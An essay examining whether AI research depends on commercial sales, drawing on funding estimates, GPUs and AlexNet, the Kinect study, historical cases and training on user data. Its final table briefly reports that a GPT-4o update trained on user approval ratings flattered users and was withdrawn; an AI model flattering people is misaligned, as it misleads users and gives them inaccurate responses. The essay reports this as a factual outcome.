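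More recent evidence is patchy. Cunningham and colleagues report that other researchers have estimated similar proportions for Chinese AI companies, partly from public filings. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the current share could be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The statement also does not cover how OpenAI now divides its computing power between research and customers. The customers' share has probably risen since 2024, because OpenAI now sells much more.

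Revenue, staff and computing power have grown at similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, that their staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. These similar rates are consistent with sales paying for research, but also with investors paying for everything and sales growing because the products improved.

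OpenAI's spending plans depend heavily on future sales. In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualised revenue was about $20 billion. He expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had since told investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Other companies are also planning on this scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that AI developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

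### If sales halved

A fall in sales slows discovery more if investors also cut their funding. Suppose, for illustration, that sales pay for 40 per cent of a laboratory's research budget, investors pay for the rest, and the elasticity of discovery with respect to the budget is 0.5. If sales halve and investors maintain their funding, the budget falls by 20 per cent and the rate of discovery by about 11 per cent (0.8^0.5 ≈ 0.89). If investors also halve their funding, the whole budget halves and the rate of discovery falls by about 29 per cent (0.5^0.5 ≈ 0.71).

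Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI, so the table also gives a lower and a higher value.

| Elasticity of discovery to budget | Fall in discovery if investors stay | Fall in discovery if investors withdraw in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 0.5 | 11 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 1 | 20 per cent | 50 per cent |

Several of these effects are too small for any existing measure of discovery to detect. An 11 per cent fall would delay a discovery due in five years by about seven months.

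A single fall in sales might also matter less than the table implies, because research budgets grow so fast. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a laboratory whose effort halved and then resumed its old growth rate would regain its previous level in less than eight months. Discoveries would come about eight months late, however long budgets stayed below the original plan.

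Slower growth in research effort would do far more damage. If research effort doubled each year instead of tripling, it would be about 70 per cent below plan after three years (8 times the starting level instead of 27). With an elasticity of 0.5, the rate of discovery would be about 46 per cent lower than planned. Cunningham and colleagues write that if progress continues to need ever more computing power, even minor obstacles to the use of AI will slow the growth of revenue, and with it the growth of computing power.

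### Would investors stay?

Some industries have attracted investment for decades despite poor profits. Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School calculated in *Can Science Be a Business?* (2006) that the combined profits of publicly traded biotechnology companies had stayed close to zero for about thirty years, though their sales had grown. Investors kept funding research because a single successful drug could make them rich, even if the industry as a whole made no money.

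Vaccine makers also acted on expectations in response to the flu policy that Finkelstein studied. They expected Medicare coverage to increase vaccination far more than it did. The actual increase was at most 15 percentage points and probably close to zero, but companies had already started new trials by the time anyone could know this, so expected sales mattered more than actual sales, at least in the short run.

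If hopes for future sales collapse, research spending can fall too. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that young American high-technology companies spent more on R&D when they had more cash coming in or could sell more shares. Changes in the supply of this money could explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s. Older companies showed no such effect, presumably because they had reserves to draw on. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more revenue than the young companies in that study, but they also rely heavily on new investment.

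OpenAI's reported target valuation of $1.4 trillion is about 20 times its annualised revenue, so anyone who buys shares at that price is mainly paying for sales in later years. Such an investor could ignore a weak quarter, but present sales are among the best available evidence about future sales. According to the same Reuters report, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, so the target is a rise of about 64 per cent in six months. Reported revenue also rose steeply that year. This fits with investors paying attention to revenue, though they may have been reacting to better models instead. In that case, a laboratory that kept improving its models could keep its investors for some time despite poor sales.

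Some of the investors are also suppliers, so several sources of money are more likely to fail together. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, while Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. If demand for AI fell generally, Microsoft and Nvidia would earn less from AI companies just when those companies needed more investment. Lenders give companies even less time than investors do, because a company that has borrowed to build a data centre owes interest even if its customers leave.

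The effect on research funding would also depend heavily on why sales had fallen. If OpenAI lost customers to a cheaper competitor, investors could still believe in the market for AI, and some of the research money would probably move to the competitor. If customers left because the models could not do the work, as happened with expert systems, investors would have reason to doubt the whole industry.

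## Commercial products as research instruments

Sales can help research even if none of the money reaches a laboratory, because researchers often use equipment developed with money from other customers. The engineers who built the first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which manufacturers were already making in large numbers for radios. Without the radio market, each tube would have cost far more.

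A mass market lowers a product's price mainly because the design costs about the same however many copies the manufacturer sells. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) puts the cost of developing a new computer chip at $30 million to $80 million. If 1,000 laboratories were the only buyers, each would have to contribute $30,000 to $80,000 to the design. With ten million buyers, each would contribute $3 to $8.

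No such market supported neural-network research in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers designed several chips for neural networks, but Hooker writes that these were short-lived because each new version cost too much without consumer sales to pay for it. Like Lisp machines, they also competed with ordinary computers that were improving very quickly. Most researchers took three decades to accept deep neural networks, and she attributes much of that delay to the lack of suitable hardware.

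### Graphics cards and AlexNet

Video games created a market for chips that happened to suit neural networks. A game has to calculate the colour of many pixels many times a second, and the calculation for one pixel hardly depends on the others. A graphics processor (GPU) therefore does many simple calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor (CPU) is better at running varied instructions in order. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which also breaks up into many simple calculations.

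Nvidia had revenue of about $4 billion in the financial year to January 2012 and spent about $1 billion on research and development. Most of the revenue came from gamers and other users of computer graphics. Purchases by neural-network researchers could not have supported a company of that size.

Researchers had tried training neural networks on GPUs since about 2004, but at first they had to express their calculations as graphics operations. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let people write general programs for its GPUs in a version of C, a common programming language. Hooker calls the GPU's arrival in AI "a hardware fluke". That is fair for the chips but less so for CUDA, which games did not need. Nvidia used revenue from gaming to develop CUDA, partly so that it could sell GPUs for scientific calculations.

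*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on two GTX 580 gaming cards. They wrote their own GPU code, and training the network's 60 million adjustable numbers took five to six days. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half the network on each card and let the cards exchange information only at certain layers.

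In the 2012 ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at what a photograph showed. The Toronto entry missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, and the runner-up missed it 26.2 per cent. The Toronto entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network still had an error rate of only 18.2 per cent.

New methods also mattered. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a simpler formula for the artificial neurons. In a small test, this cut the training steps needed to reach a given error rate to about a sixth, and they wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. But they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", which is close to saying that their progress depended on other people buying GPUs.

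Without video games, a result like AlexNet might have come a few years later, and from a company rather than a university. As a rough calculation, suppose a gaming card did ten times as much neural-network training per dollar as a CPU. If CPU performance per dollar improved at its long-run rate of 1.5 times a year, CPUs would have matched the card about six years later (1.5^5.7 ≈ 10). A rich company could have gone ahead sooner by buying more CPUs. Hooker mentions that a Google group used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 for a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another group solved the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores.

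### The photographs

AlexNet also needed labelled photographs, and consumer services helped to provide them. The photographs came from ImageNet, the project of Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, and her student Jia Deng. They first planned to employ students to check the images, according to their slides on the project's history, *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017). They had 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each. Having three people check every image, at two images a second, would have taken 600 million seconds of work, or about 19 years without a break.

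They then considered having software do part of the labelling, but rejected this because the labels could be no better than the best algorithms of the time. Instead, they used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for paying people to do small tasks. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled images for the project. According to the project's conference poster, ImageNet (2009), the team found the pictures through Google, MSN, Yahoo and the photo-sharing site Flickr, and had several people label each one, with an average accuracy of over 97 per cent. The collection had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories when Deng et al. (2009) described it in *ImageNet*. It later grew to about 15 million images, of which the contest used roughly 1.2 million for training.

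None of these companies set out to help computer-vision research. Amazon originally devised Mechanical Turk to find duplicate pages in its product catalogue, and the search engines made their money from advertising. The project also needed academic work that had no commercial market. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English words and their relationships that Princeton psychologists began in the 1980s.

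Gaming cards, web search and Mechanical Turk all show that commerce can speed up AI research, but they are poor evidence that *AI* sales do. If a government had banned the sale of all neural-network products in 2005, gamers would still have bought graphics cards and people would still have put their holiday photographs online.

### Who pays for the chips now

Frontier research no longer depends on gamers in this way. Google's researchers trained the first transformer in 2017 on eight Nvidia P100s, which are data-centre chips. Frontier laboratories in 2026 also rely on data-centre chips, chiefly Nvidia's GPUs, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. University groups still run smaller experiments on gaming cards.

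Nvidia's customers have changed too. In the financial year to January 2025, its data-centre business brought in about $115 billion and its gaming business about $11 billion. Most of the data-centre money came from cloud-computing companies and others building AI systems. They paid with revenue from AI customers, money from investors who expected such revenue, and profits from older businesses such as advertising. A ban on AI products would now remove much of the reason to develop the next chip, as well as affecting laboratories' own budgets.

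The best chips are still expensive despite the new market. A leading one costs tens of thousands of dollars, compared with about $500 for each of AlexNet's cards, though it also does far more. Nvidia's gross margin in the same financial year was about 75 per cent, so the direct costs of its products took up only a quarter of its revenue. When factories cannot keep up with demand, commercial buyers raise the price for everyone else. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were also buying graphics cards, gamers had to pay well above list price for many of them. A mass market therefore lowers prices for researchers only if manufacturers can expand production and competition makes them pass on the savings.

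### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. *Wright's law* generalises this to other products. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative output, meaning all the units made so far. As a formula:

c(x) = c(1) × x^(−b)

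Here c(x) is the cost of the unit made when cumulative output reaches x, and c(1) is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a 20 per cent fall corresponds to b ≈ 0.32. In 1994 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied seven generations of computer memory chips and found that costs fell by an average of about 20 per cent per doubling.

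Suppose a manufacturer has made a million chips, the next one costs $100, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%. If researchers are the only customers and buy 50,000 a year, cumulative output takes 20 years to double and the cost falls to $80. If gamers buy 20 million a year, cumulative output passes 400 million in the same 20 years, which is more than eight doublings, and the cost falls to about $15.

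This calculation assumes that production causes the saving, but costs and output could follow the same pattern even if it did not. If discoveries in university physics departments cut the cost of chips by 20 per cent every year, and cumulative output happened to double every year, a graph of cost against cumulative output would fit Wright's law perfectly even though sales had contributed nothing. Cheaper chips also attract more buyers, so falling costs may cause the rise in output. Cause and effect are especially hard to separate in the chip industry because both output and performance per dollar grew fairly steadily for decades.

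The Second World War offers a better test, because governments ordered weapons in quantities that had little to do with falling costs. A 2022 study by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer attributed about half of the wartime fall in costs to accumulated production and half to a trend that would have continued anyway. Nobody knows whether chips behave like wartime aeroplanes and tanks, but if they do, a simple graph would exaggerate the effect of sales by about a factor of two.

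Even the full effect would be small over a year or two. Suppose cumulative output of AI chips was expected to double this year, but sales are only half as large as expected. Cumulative output then grows by 50 per cent and cost falls by about 12 per cent instead of 20, so chips are about 10 per cent more expensive than expected. A laboratory with a fixed budget could buy about 9 per cent fewer. With the elasticity of 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk use, its research output would be about 2 per cent lower. A permanently smaller market would matter more, because the missed doublings would add up.

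### The Kinect experiment

When Microsoft launched the Kinect in November 2010, it unintentionally created one of the most direct tests of how a commercial product affects computing research. The Kinect was a $150 accessory for the Xbox games console that let people play by moving their bodies. It contained a depth-sensing camera and software that tracked people in three dimensions. Researchers who wanted such data had previously used 3D cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and had to write much of the software themselves.

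Microsoft sold more than 8 million Kinects in about two months, but did not intend researchers to use them. An electronics company offered a prize for software that would connect the Kinect to an ordinary computer, and Microsoft responded by threatening to involve the police. A Spanish student, Héctor Martín, won the prize on the day the Kinect went on sale in Europe, a week after the American launch, and Microsoft soon dropped its objections. For researchers, the Kinect was therefore a sudden and unexpected change.

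Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, measured the effect using publications in electrical engineering and computer science. They compared two groups of motion-sensing researchers with similar researchers who did not work on motion sensing. *Established* researchers had published on motion sensing before the launch, and *newcomers* first did so afterwards. The study matched researchers on earlier output, number of co-authors and breadth of topics, and, for newcomers, also on how closely their co-authors were connected to the field.

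| Group | Papers per person per year, 2007–2010 | Papers per person per year, 2011–2014 | Estimated effect of the Kinect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established researchers | 1.18 | 1.25 | 9 per cent more |
| Their comparison group | 1.21 | 1.15 | |
| Newcomers | 1.07 | 1.68 | 65 per cent more |
| Their comparison group | 1.09 | 1.02 | |

The direction of research also changed. Out of about 50 topics in the field, newcomers covered roughly two more each year than their comparison group, and established researchers covered about a third of a topic more. One newcomer who had worked on sound began using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), Florenta Teodoridis found that the cheaper technology reduced the need for motion-sensing specialists in research teams. Specialists from other areas joined instead, by working with researchers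 who had broader knowledge.

The 65 per cent is probably too high because of how Furman and Teodoridis defined newcomers. A person who writes many papers after 2010 is more likely to write at least one on motion sensing. If each paper had a 5 per cent chance of being on the subject, someone who wrote ten papers would have about a 40 per cent chance of counting as a newcomer, compared with about 10 per cent for someone who wrote two. Newcomers would then look unusually productive even if the Kinect had no effect. Newcomers also published 36 per cent more on other subjects, which Furman and Teodoridis treat as a wider benefit of the Kinect, but the same selection effect could produce that result.

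The 9 per cent figure for established researchers is more reliable, since they had entered the field before the launch. Weighting papers by citations hardly changes it. AlexNet made computer vision fashionable in 2012, which could also have raised their output, but the gap had already opened in 2011. The study cannot separate the effects of the Kinect's price, its built-in software and the publicity around it. The authors think the software mattered more than the price, because a saving of about $10,000 is small for a laboratory that already specialises in the subject.

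These results have two further limits as evidence on whether the pace of basic research depends on the pace of commercialisation. A 9 per cent rise in papers does not imply an equal rise in basic discoveries. The study also measures the effect of the Kinect's release, not how that effect varied with sales. If only 4 million people had bought a Kinect at $150, researchers would have had the same instrument. Sales still mattered, because Microsoft would probably not have developed the Kinect, or priced it at $150, without expecting millions of customers.

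### The hardware lottery

Cheap commercial equipment helps only research that can use it. Hooker calls it a *hardware lottery* when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s suited expert systems and were poor at training neural networks. When GPUs arrived, neural networks had the advantage. The transformer also suits GPUs because it can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order.

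Hooker argues that commerce strengthens this selection. A chip takes two to three years to develop and is profitable only if people use it for more than three years, so companies design for methods that are already commercially successful. Her example of an idea held back by this is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to help networks recognise objects from different angles. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which engineers had optimised for other operations.

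Hooker believes that such mismatches delay progress, and the long neglect of neural networks supports her view. But a chip that suits one method does not by itself make other methods harder to pursue. Suppose a new chip makes experiments on method A ten times cheaper and leaves the cost of experiments on method B unchanged. Researchers can still do everything they could before, and more, so discovery should speed up at first. It slows down later only if B would have led to something better and researchers abandon it, perhaps because A gives quicker results. Capsule networks fit this description, because researchers could still run them on CPUs and the new chips only made the alternatives look better.

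*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) accepts that the hardware lottery can speed up some research while holding back other ideas. It warns that chips designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. The example is weak because most text-diffusion models contain a transformer and run on the same GPUs. Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop methods for chips not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them.

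The effect on the direction of research is therefore much easier to establish than the effect on its rate. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. For the decade after 2012, the net effect on the rate was probably positive, because deep learning, the method that suited the available hardware, turned out to be so productive. That judgement could change if deep learning stops yielding new discoveries and the better alternative runs badly on today's chips.

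## Problems and data that come from use

People who use a technology can also help researchers directly. They run into problems that nobody can explain, and a researcher who investigates one may discover something general. They also leave records of what they did, which an AI system can learn from, but these mostly improve existing systems rather than lead to basic discoveries.

A company can discover problems and collect data without selling a product, by trying it out on its own staff or giving it away. Research may therefore depend on use without depending on commercialisation.

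### Steam engines and the theory of heat

Companies sold steam engines for about a century before anyone had a good theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's first successful engine began pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley, England, in 1712. In 1769 James Watt patented a design that used less coal, and his firm installed its first engines in 1776. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, in which he complained that people still improved engines almost by chance. He asked two questions that mattered to anyone buying coal for an engine: whether there was a limit to the work the engine could get from a given amount of heat, and whether some other substance would do better than steam.

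Carnot imagined a perfect engine that could also run backwards. Running forwards, it takes heat from a hot body, produces work and releases heat to a cold body. Running backwards, it uses the same amount of work to return the heat. If some other engine got more work from the same heat, part of its output could drive the perfect engine backwards and put all the heat back, with some work left over for nothing. Carnot took this to be impossible. No engine could therefore beat the perfect one, whatever substance it used, and the limit depended only on the two temperatures. William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Rudolf Clausius corrected Carnot's idea of heat around 1850, which led to the modern formula for the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work:

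1 − T(cold) ÷ T(hot)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 16 per cent (1 − 313/373). With the boiler at 150°C, which requires steam at higher pressure, the limit rises to about 26 per cent. The formula helps to explain why the high-pressure engines already on sale in Carnot's time could save fuel.

Without commercial engines, probably no one would have asked Carnot's question in 1824. But the number of engines sold seems to have mattered much less than their existence. Britain had far more engines than France, yet the theory came from France, 112 years after Newcomen's engine. Few scientists noticed it for another decade.

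### Noise on the telephone

A commercial telephone service led to the discovery of radio waves from space. In 1927 AT&T opened a transatlantic service by radio and charged $75 for the first three minutes. Customers paying that much expected clear calls, so AT&T's Bell Laboratories asked a young physicist, Karl Jansky, to find the source of the static. He built a rotating aerial in New Jersey and traced most of the noise to thunderstorms. A faint hiss remained, and it peaked about four minutes earlier each day. The stars rise earlier by the same amount, so the source had to lie outside the solar system. In 1933 Jansky announced that the hiss came from the direction of the centre of the Milky Way.

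AT&T's commercial problem had led to a discovery that nobody else was looking for, and this was the beginning of radio astronomy. But once Bell had its answer about the static, it moved Jansky to other work and did little to continue the research. Grote Reber, a radio engineer, took the next important step in 1937, when he built a dish in his own garden.

In 1964, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the cosmic background radiation, heat left over from the early universe, while working at Bell. They wanted to do radio astronomy with a large horn-shaped aerial that the company had built to receive signals bounced off a satellite and no longer needed for that. Wherever they pointed it, the aerial picked up slightly more noise than they could explain. The noise remained after they checked the equipment and cleaned out pigeon droppings, because it came from the background radiation.

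Commerce probably did not bring this discovery forward by much. A group at Princeton under Robert Dicke expected the radiation and was already building a receiver to find it. Dicke's colleagues published their own measurement in 1966, so without Bell's aerial the discovery might have come roughly a year later. Here too, Bell's main contribution was an instrument, since its customers had not complained about this noise.

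### Is science outside the economy?

Nathan Rosenberg, who with Mowery had criticised the demand-pull studies, used cases like these in his 1982 essay "How Exogenous Is Science?". Something is *exogenous* to the economy if it changes for reasons outside the economy, as the weather does. Rosenberg thought economists were wrong to treat science as exogenous. People had made steel and wine long before anyone understood the chemistry, and the problems they ran into gave scientists something to explain. Industry also made some explanations worth paying for. Few American universities taught solid-state physics before Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947, but physicists then moved into the field in large numbers.

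The transistor example shows that commercial promise can redirect basic research. The effect on the overall rate of discovery is unclear, because the example doesn't show how much research the physicists would have done in the fields they left.

In 1986 Rosenberg and Stephen Kline, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, proposed the *chain-linked model* to replace the linear model. In their model, innovation usually starts with an unmet need. Engineers then design something, test it, redesign it, and produce and sell it, and what they learn at any stage may send them back to an earlier one. When they get stuck, they first look for an answer in existing knowledge, and they need new research only if that fails.

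The model describes how use can lead to discovery, but a technology can sell in enormous quantities without anyone needing to do new research. If existing knowledge solves most of the problems that customers find, doubling the number of customers may produce very little new science.

Stokes rejected the division between research for understanding and research for use. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) he classified research by whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only understanding in his work on the atom, Thomas Edison sought only a use in his work on electric lighting, and Louis Pasteur sought both. In 1856 a distiller in Lille asked Pasteur why some of his beet alcohol was going sour, and the work that followed helped Pasteur show that living microbes cause fermentation.

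Pasteur's example suggests that research with practical aims can also be fundamental. But AI research does not fit Stokes's scheme very well, because an AI method can be useful almost everywhere without anyone understanding why it works. Judged by Stokes's questions, much of the most influential AI work looks more like Edison's than Pasteur's.

All these cases are also subject to selection bias. Historians remember Jansky, and not the many engineers who traced static to faulty wiring, because his came from the Milky Way. One way to reduce the bias is to trace a set of innovations back to their origins. The TRACES study did this, and its results favoured undirected research. Another way is to check whether basic research increases when a market grows. It did not clearly do so in the medical data of Byrski and colleagues.

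A rough check is possible for AI too, using the five discoveries of 1989 to 2006 described earlier and the four that followed AlexNet. Researchers developed convolutional networks on the Postal Service's ZIP codes, and attention and the transformer on translation. Three of the nine discoveries were therefore closely connected to a practical service. The list is short and includes only famous successes, but it suggests that problems from use are an important source of discoveries, though not the usual one.

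### Translation and the transformer

Google Translate had more than 500 million users by 2016, so translation is a good place to look for customers' influence on AI research. In 2014 the standard neural network for translation did badly on long sentences. It compressed each sentence into a single fixed-length list of numbers, then wrote the translation from that list.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern at the University of Montreal, found a solution with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio. Their network used a method now called *attention*: it kept a separate record of every word in the original and, before writing each new word, calculated how much weight to give each record. In an account that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau said the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Attention was developed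 to solve a translation problem, but Google's customers had no direct part in it.

Google then built attention into the translation system it launched in 2016. That system still used LSTMs, whose word-by-word processing made training slow. The transformer dropped LSTMs and relied on attention alone.

Illia Polosukhin and Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, have described commercial pressures behind the work. According to a history in *Wired* in March 2024, Polosukhin was trying to answer questions directly on Google's search page, where a reply had to come within milliseconds. Uszkoreit suggested self-attention, in which a network interprets each word by weighting the other words in the same text. At an Nvidia conference that month, Uszkoreit recalled that Google could produce training data faster than it could train its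 best networks, so simpler, faster networks sometimes did better. Few university groups had either problem in 2017.

However, the group trained the transformer on public data rather than data from Google's users. It used collections of translated sentences from an annual research contest, including about 4.5 million English–German pairs. The transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, at least 2 points above the previous best. The group was looking for a general method from the start. The title of an early design document included the words "various tasks", and the group also tested the transformer on analysing English grammar.

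Google's products therefore probably brought the transformer forward, mainly by making slow networks expensive. Without them, it might have arrived only slightly later. Facebook published a translation system that also avoided processing text word by word in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper. Facebook had a translation service too, so if one company had lost its customers, another could still have made a similar discovery, but a fall in demand across the industry would have mattered more.

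### Learning by doing

Narayanan and Kapoor think use now matters to AI for a different reason. Narayanan writes in his World Bank slides that "learning from the internet is over." He argues that developers have already used most of the public text, so AI must learn by doing. Much of what remains is hard to collect. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, quotes their argument that companies keep valuable knowledge secret and never write much of the rest down. AI that goes beyond existing human knowledge may also need experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, which society will not let developers speed up at will.

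If AI has to learn these things through use, the pace of adoption limits the pace of innovation. A developer must release a system, wait for it to fail, improve it, and persuade more people to try it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for self-driving cars, because developers could not safely put cars that drove poorly on many roads at once.

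As a system improves, its failures become rarer, which slows the loop. Suppose a developer needs to see 100 failures to make the next improvement. An AI travel agent that fails once in 100 bookings would need about 10,000 bookings to produce them, and one that fails once in 10,000 would need about a million. Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, calls this progress a "march of nines", from 90 per cent reliability to 99, 99.9 and so on, with each nine taking about the same amount of work. Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes an interview in which he says that a demonstration is not enough and that "you need the actual product".

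Self-driving cars show that AI developers can learn from real-world use before they have paying customers. Waymo's cars had driven 10 million miles on public roads by October 2018, and the company launched its first paid taxi service that December. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, had funded nearly ten years of testing and development by then. A rich owner could therefore support this learning without revenue, although its money could not make it safe to put a million untested cars on the road.

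The loop also mostly improves a system's performance at one job, which is closer to productionisation than to basic discovery. *AI as Normal Technology* describes OpenAI engineers working with the machinery company John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised recommendations for pesticide use. Such work could expose a general weakness in language models and lead to a new method, but more often it will just improve the recommendations.

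### Can laboratories learn enough alone?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, Ajeya Cotra's main reply to Narayanan was that skills might transfer between tasks. A company could train its models on games, computer code and simulated tasks, and use them internally, until they learned new jobs quickly. Ten million attempts at video games might then cut the number of real examples a model needs to learn a lawyer's job from 10 million to 10,000. Cotra also thought models were unreliable largely because they were bad at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. If they got better at this, developers might not have to collect failures separately for every job.

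A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few tens of hours. A learner therefore does not always need millions of miles of driving, and a better learning method could remove much of the limit that collecting driving data puts on progress. That method would be a basic discovery, and researchers might find it without any customers.

Narayanan accepted several tests of his view. He would find it very convincing evidence against that view if developers produced a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent that could shop reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell would also count. He distinguished tasks where mistakes matter little, such as writing a research report, from tasks where they are serious, such as buying things. In 2025, agents were doing better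 at the first kind.

Even in Cotra's scenario, research would depend partly on commercialisation. She imagined companies that direct most of their effort towards AI that can do research, and build only the products they need "to keep investors excited for the next round". Their laboratories would still need money, though not customers' data.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues against her. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but expects a laboratory cut off from the economy to produce models that are good only at tests. For most jobs, he says, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, so a model that learns faster from data would still lack the data it needs. He thinks simulation won't fill the gap, because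 buyers reveal what they want only when somebody offers it to them. He also reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding test.

Reed's argument is less persuasive about basic discovery in AI than about running a company or winning an election, where it is persuasive. He doubts that researchers could judge a new learning method without a varied supply of real problems, but they have often judged new methods on artificial or public problems. Q-learning and the transformer both passed such tests before anyone built a business on them.

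Self-play is a clear example of training without users. AlphaZero, a general method for games, started with only the rules of each game and no human examples. Scientific American reported that it reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But a game has a perfect simulator and a clear winner. In ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game* (2017), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati noted that few real tasks allow unlimited practice. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington also told Quanta Magazine (2018) that he was not sure AlphaZero's ideas would generalise easily.

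In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that the same approach could work far outside games. It took a language model that had learned from existing text and gave it mathematics and coding problems without worked solutions. A simple program checked the final answers or ran the code, and training reinforced whatever had led to a correct result. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems the model solved on its first try rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model also learned to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its own steps.

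DeepSeek's experiment produced a basic finding by the standard of general use, though OpenAI had probably found something similar for o1 without publishing it. The experiment did not need data from AI customers. The output of the resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used additional examples to train a more presentable version, R1, which was mostly productionisation.

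It remains unclear how far such training transfers to work that no program can check. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter essay, argued that the training helped mainly in areas covered by the model's earlier training, and that AI research was too messy to check automatically. A year later Reed still saw no compelling evidence of broad transfer. He pointed to specialist companies whose engineers may spend a week building one practice environment to correct one observed weakness. If this is typical, laboratories can get training problems without customers, but they must pay expensive engineers to build them.

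Driving offers a more direct test of Narayanan's challenge. Weights & Biases' *Does self play RL solve self driving* describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which copies of one network controlled cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians and learned from one another. They covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about 100 times the distance Waymo's test cars had driven on public roads by October 2018, and trained without any recordings of human driving. The resulting driver beat specialised systems on leading benchmarks. This weakens the claim that learning to drive needs years on the road. However, some of those benchmarks came from recordings of real traffic, and the experiment did not show that the system could drive safely on real roads, where it would have to avoid even rare failures.

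### Training on what users do

Developers also train models on data from their own products' users, and a few have published results. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) to follow instructions partly on prompts that customers had sent to an earlier model, with contractors ranking the answers. In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as one of several signals for an update to GPT-4o. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, trains its models on how programmers react to them. In September 2025 it reported on Tab, which suggests the next piece of code, and in March 2026 on Composer, which carries out longer tasks.

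| System | What users contributed | Published result | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Realistic prompts | Contractors preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger | Product improvement based on an earlier discovery |
| GPT-4o update | Approval or disapproval of answers | The model flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days | None; the product got worse |
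| Cursor Tab | Acceptance or rejection of suggestions | 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate | Product improvement |
| Cursor Composer | Reactions to the code it wrote | About 2 per cent more edits stayed in users' code, and about 3 per cent fewer users sent dissatisfied replies | Product improvement |

None of these gains is in itself a basic discovery. InstructGPT comes closest because it showed how much a known method, learning from people's comparisons, could do for language models. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already published an influential version of that method in 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. Customers' prompts made InstructGPT more useful, but they did not supply the underlying idea.

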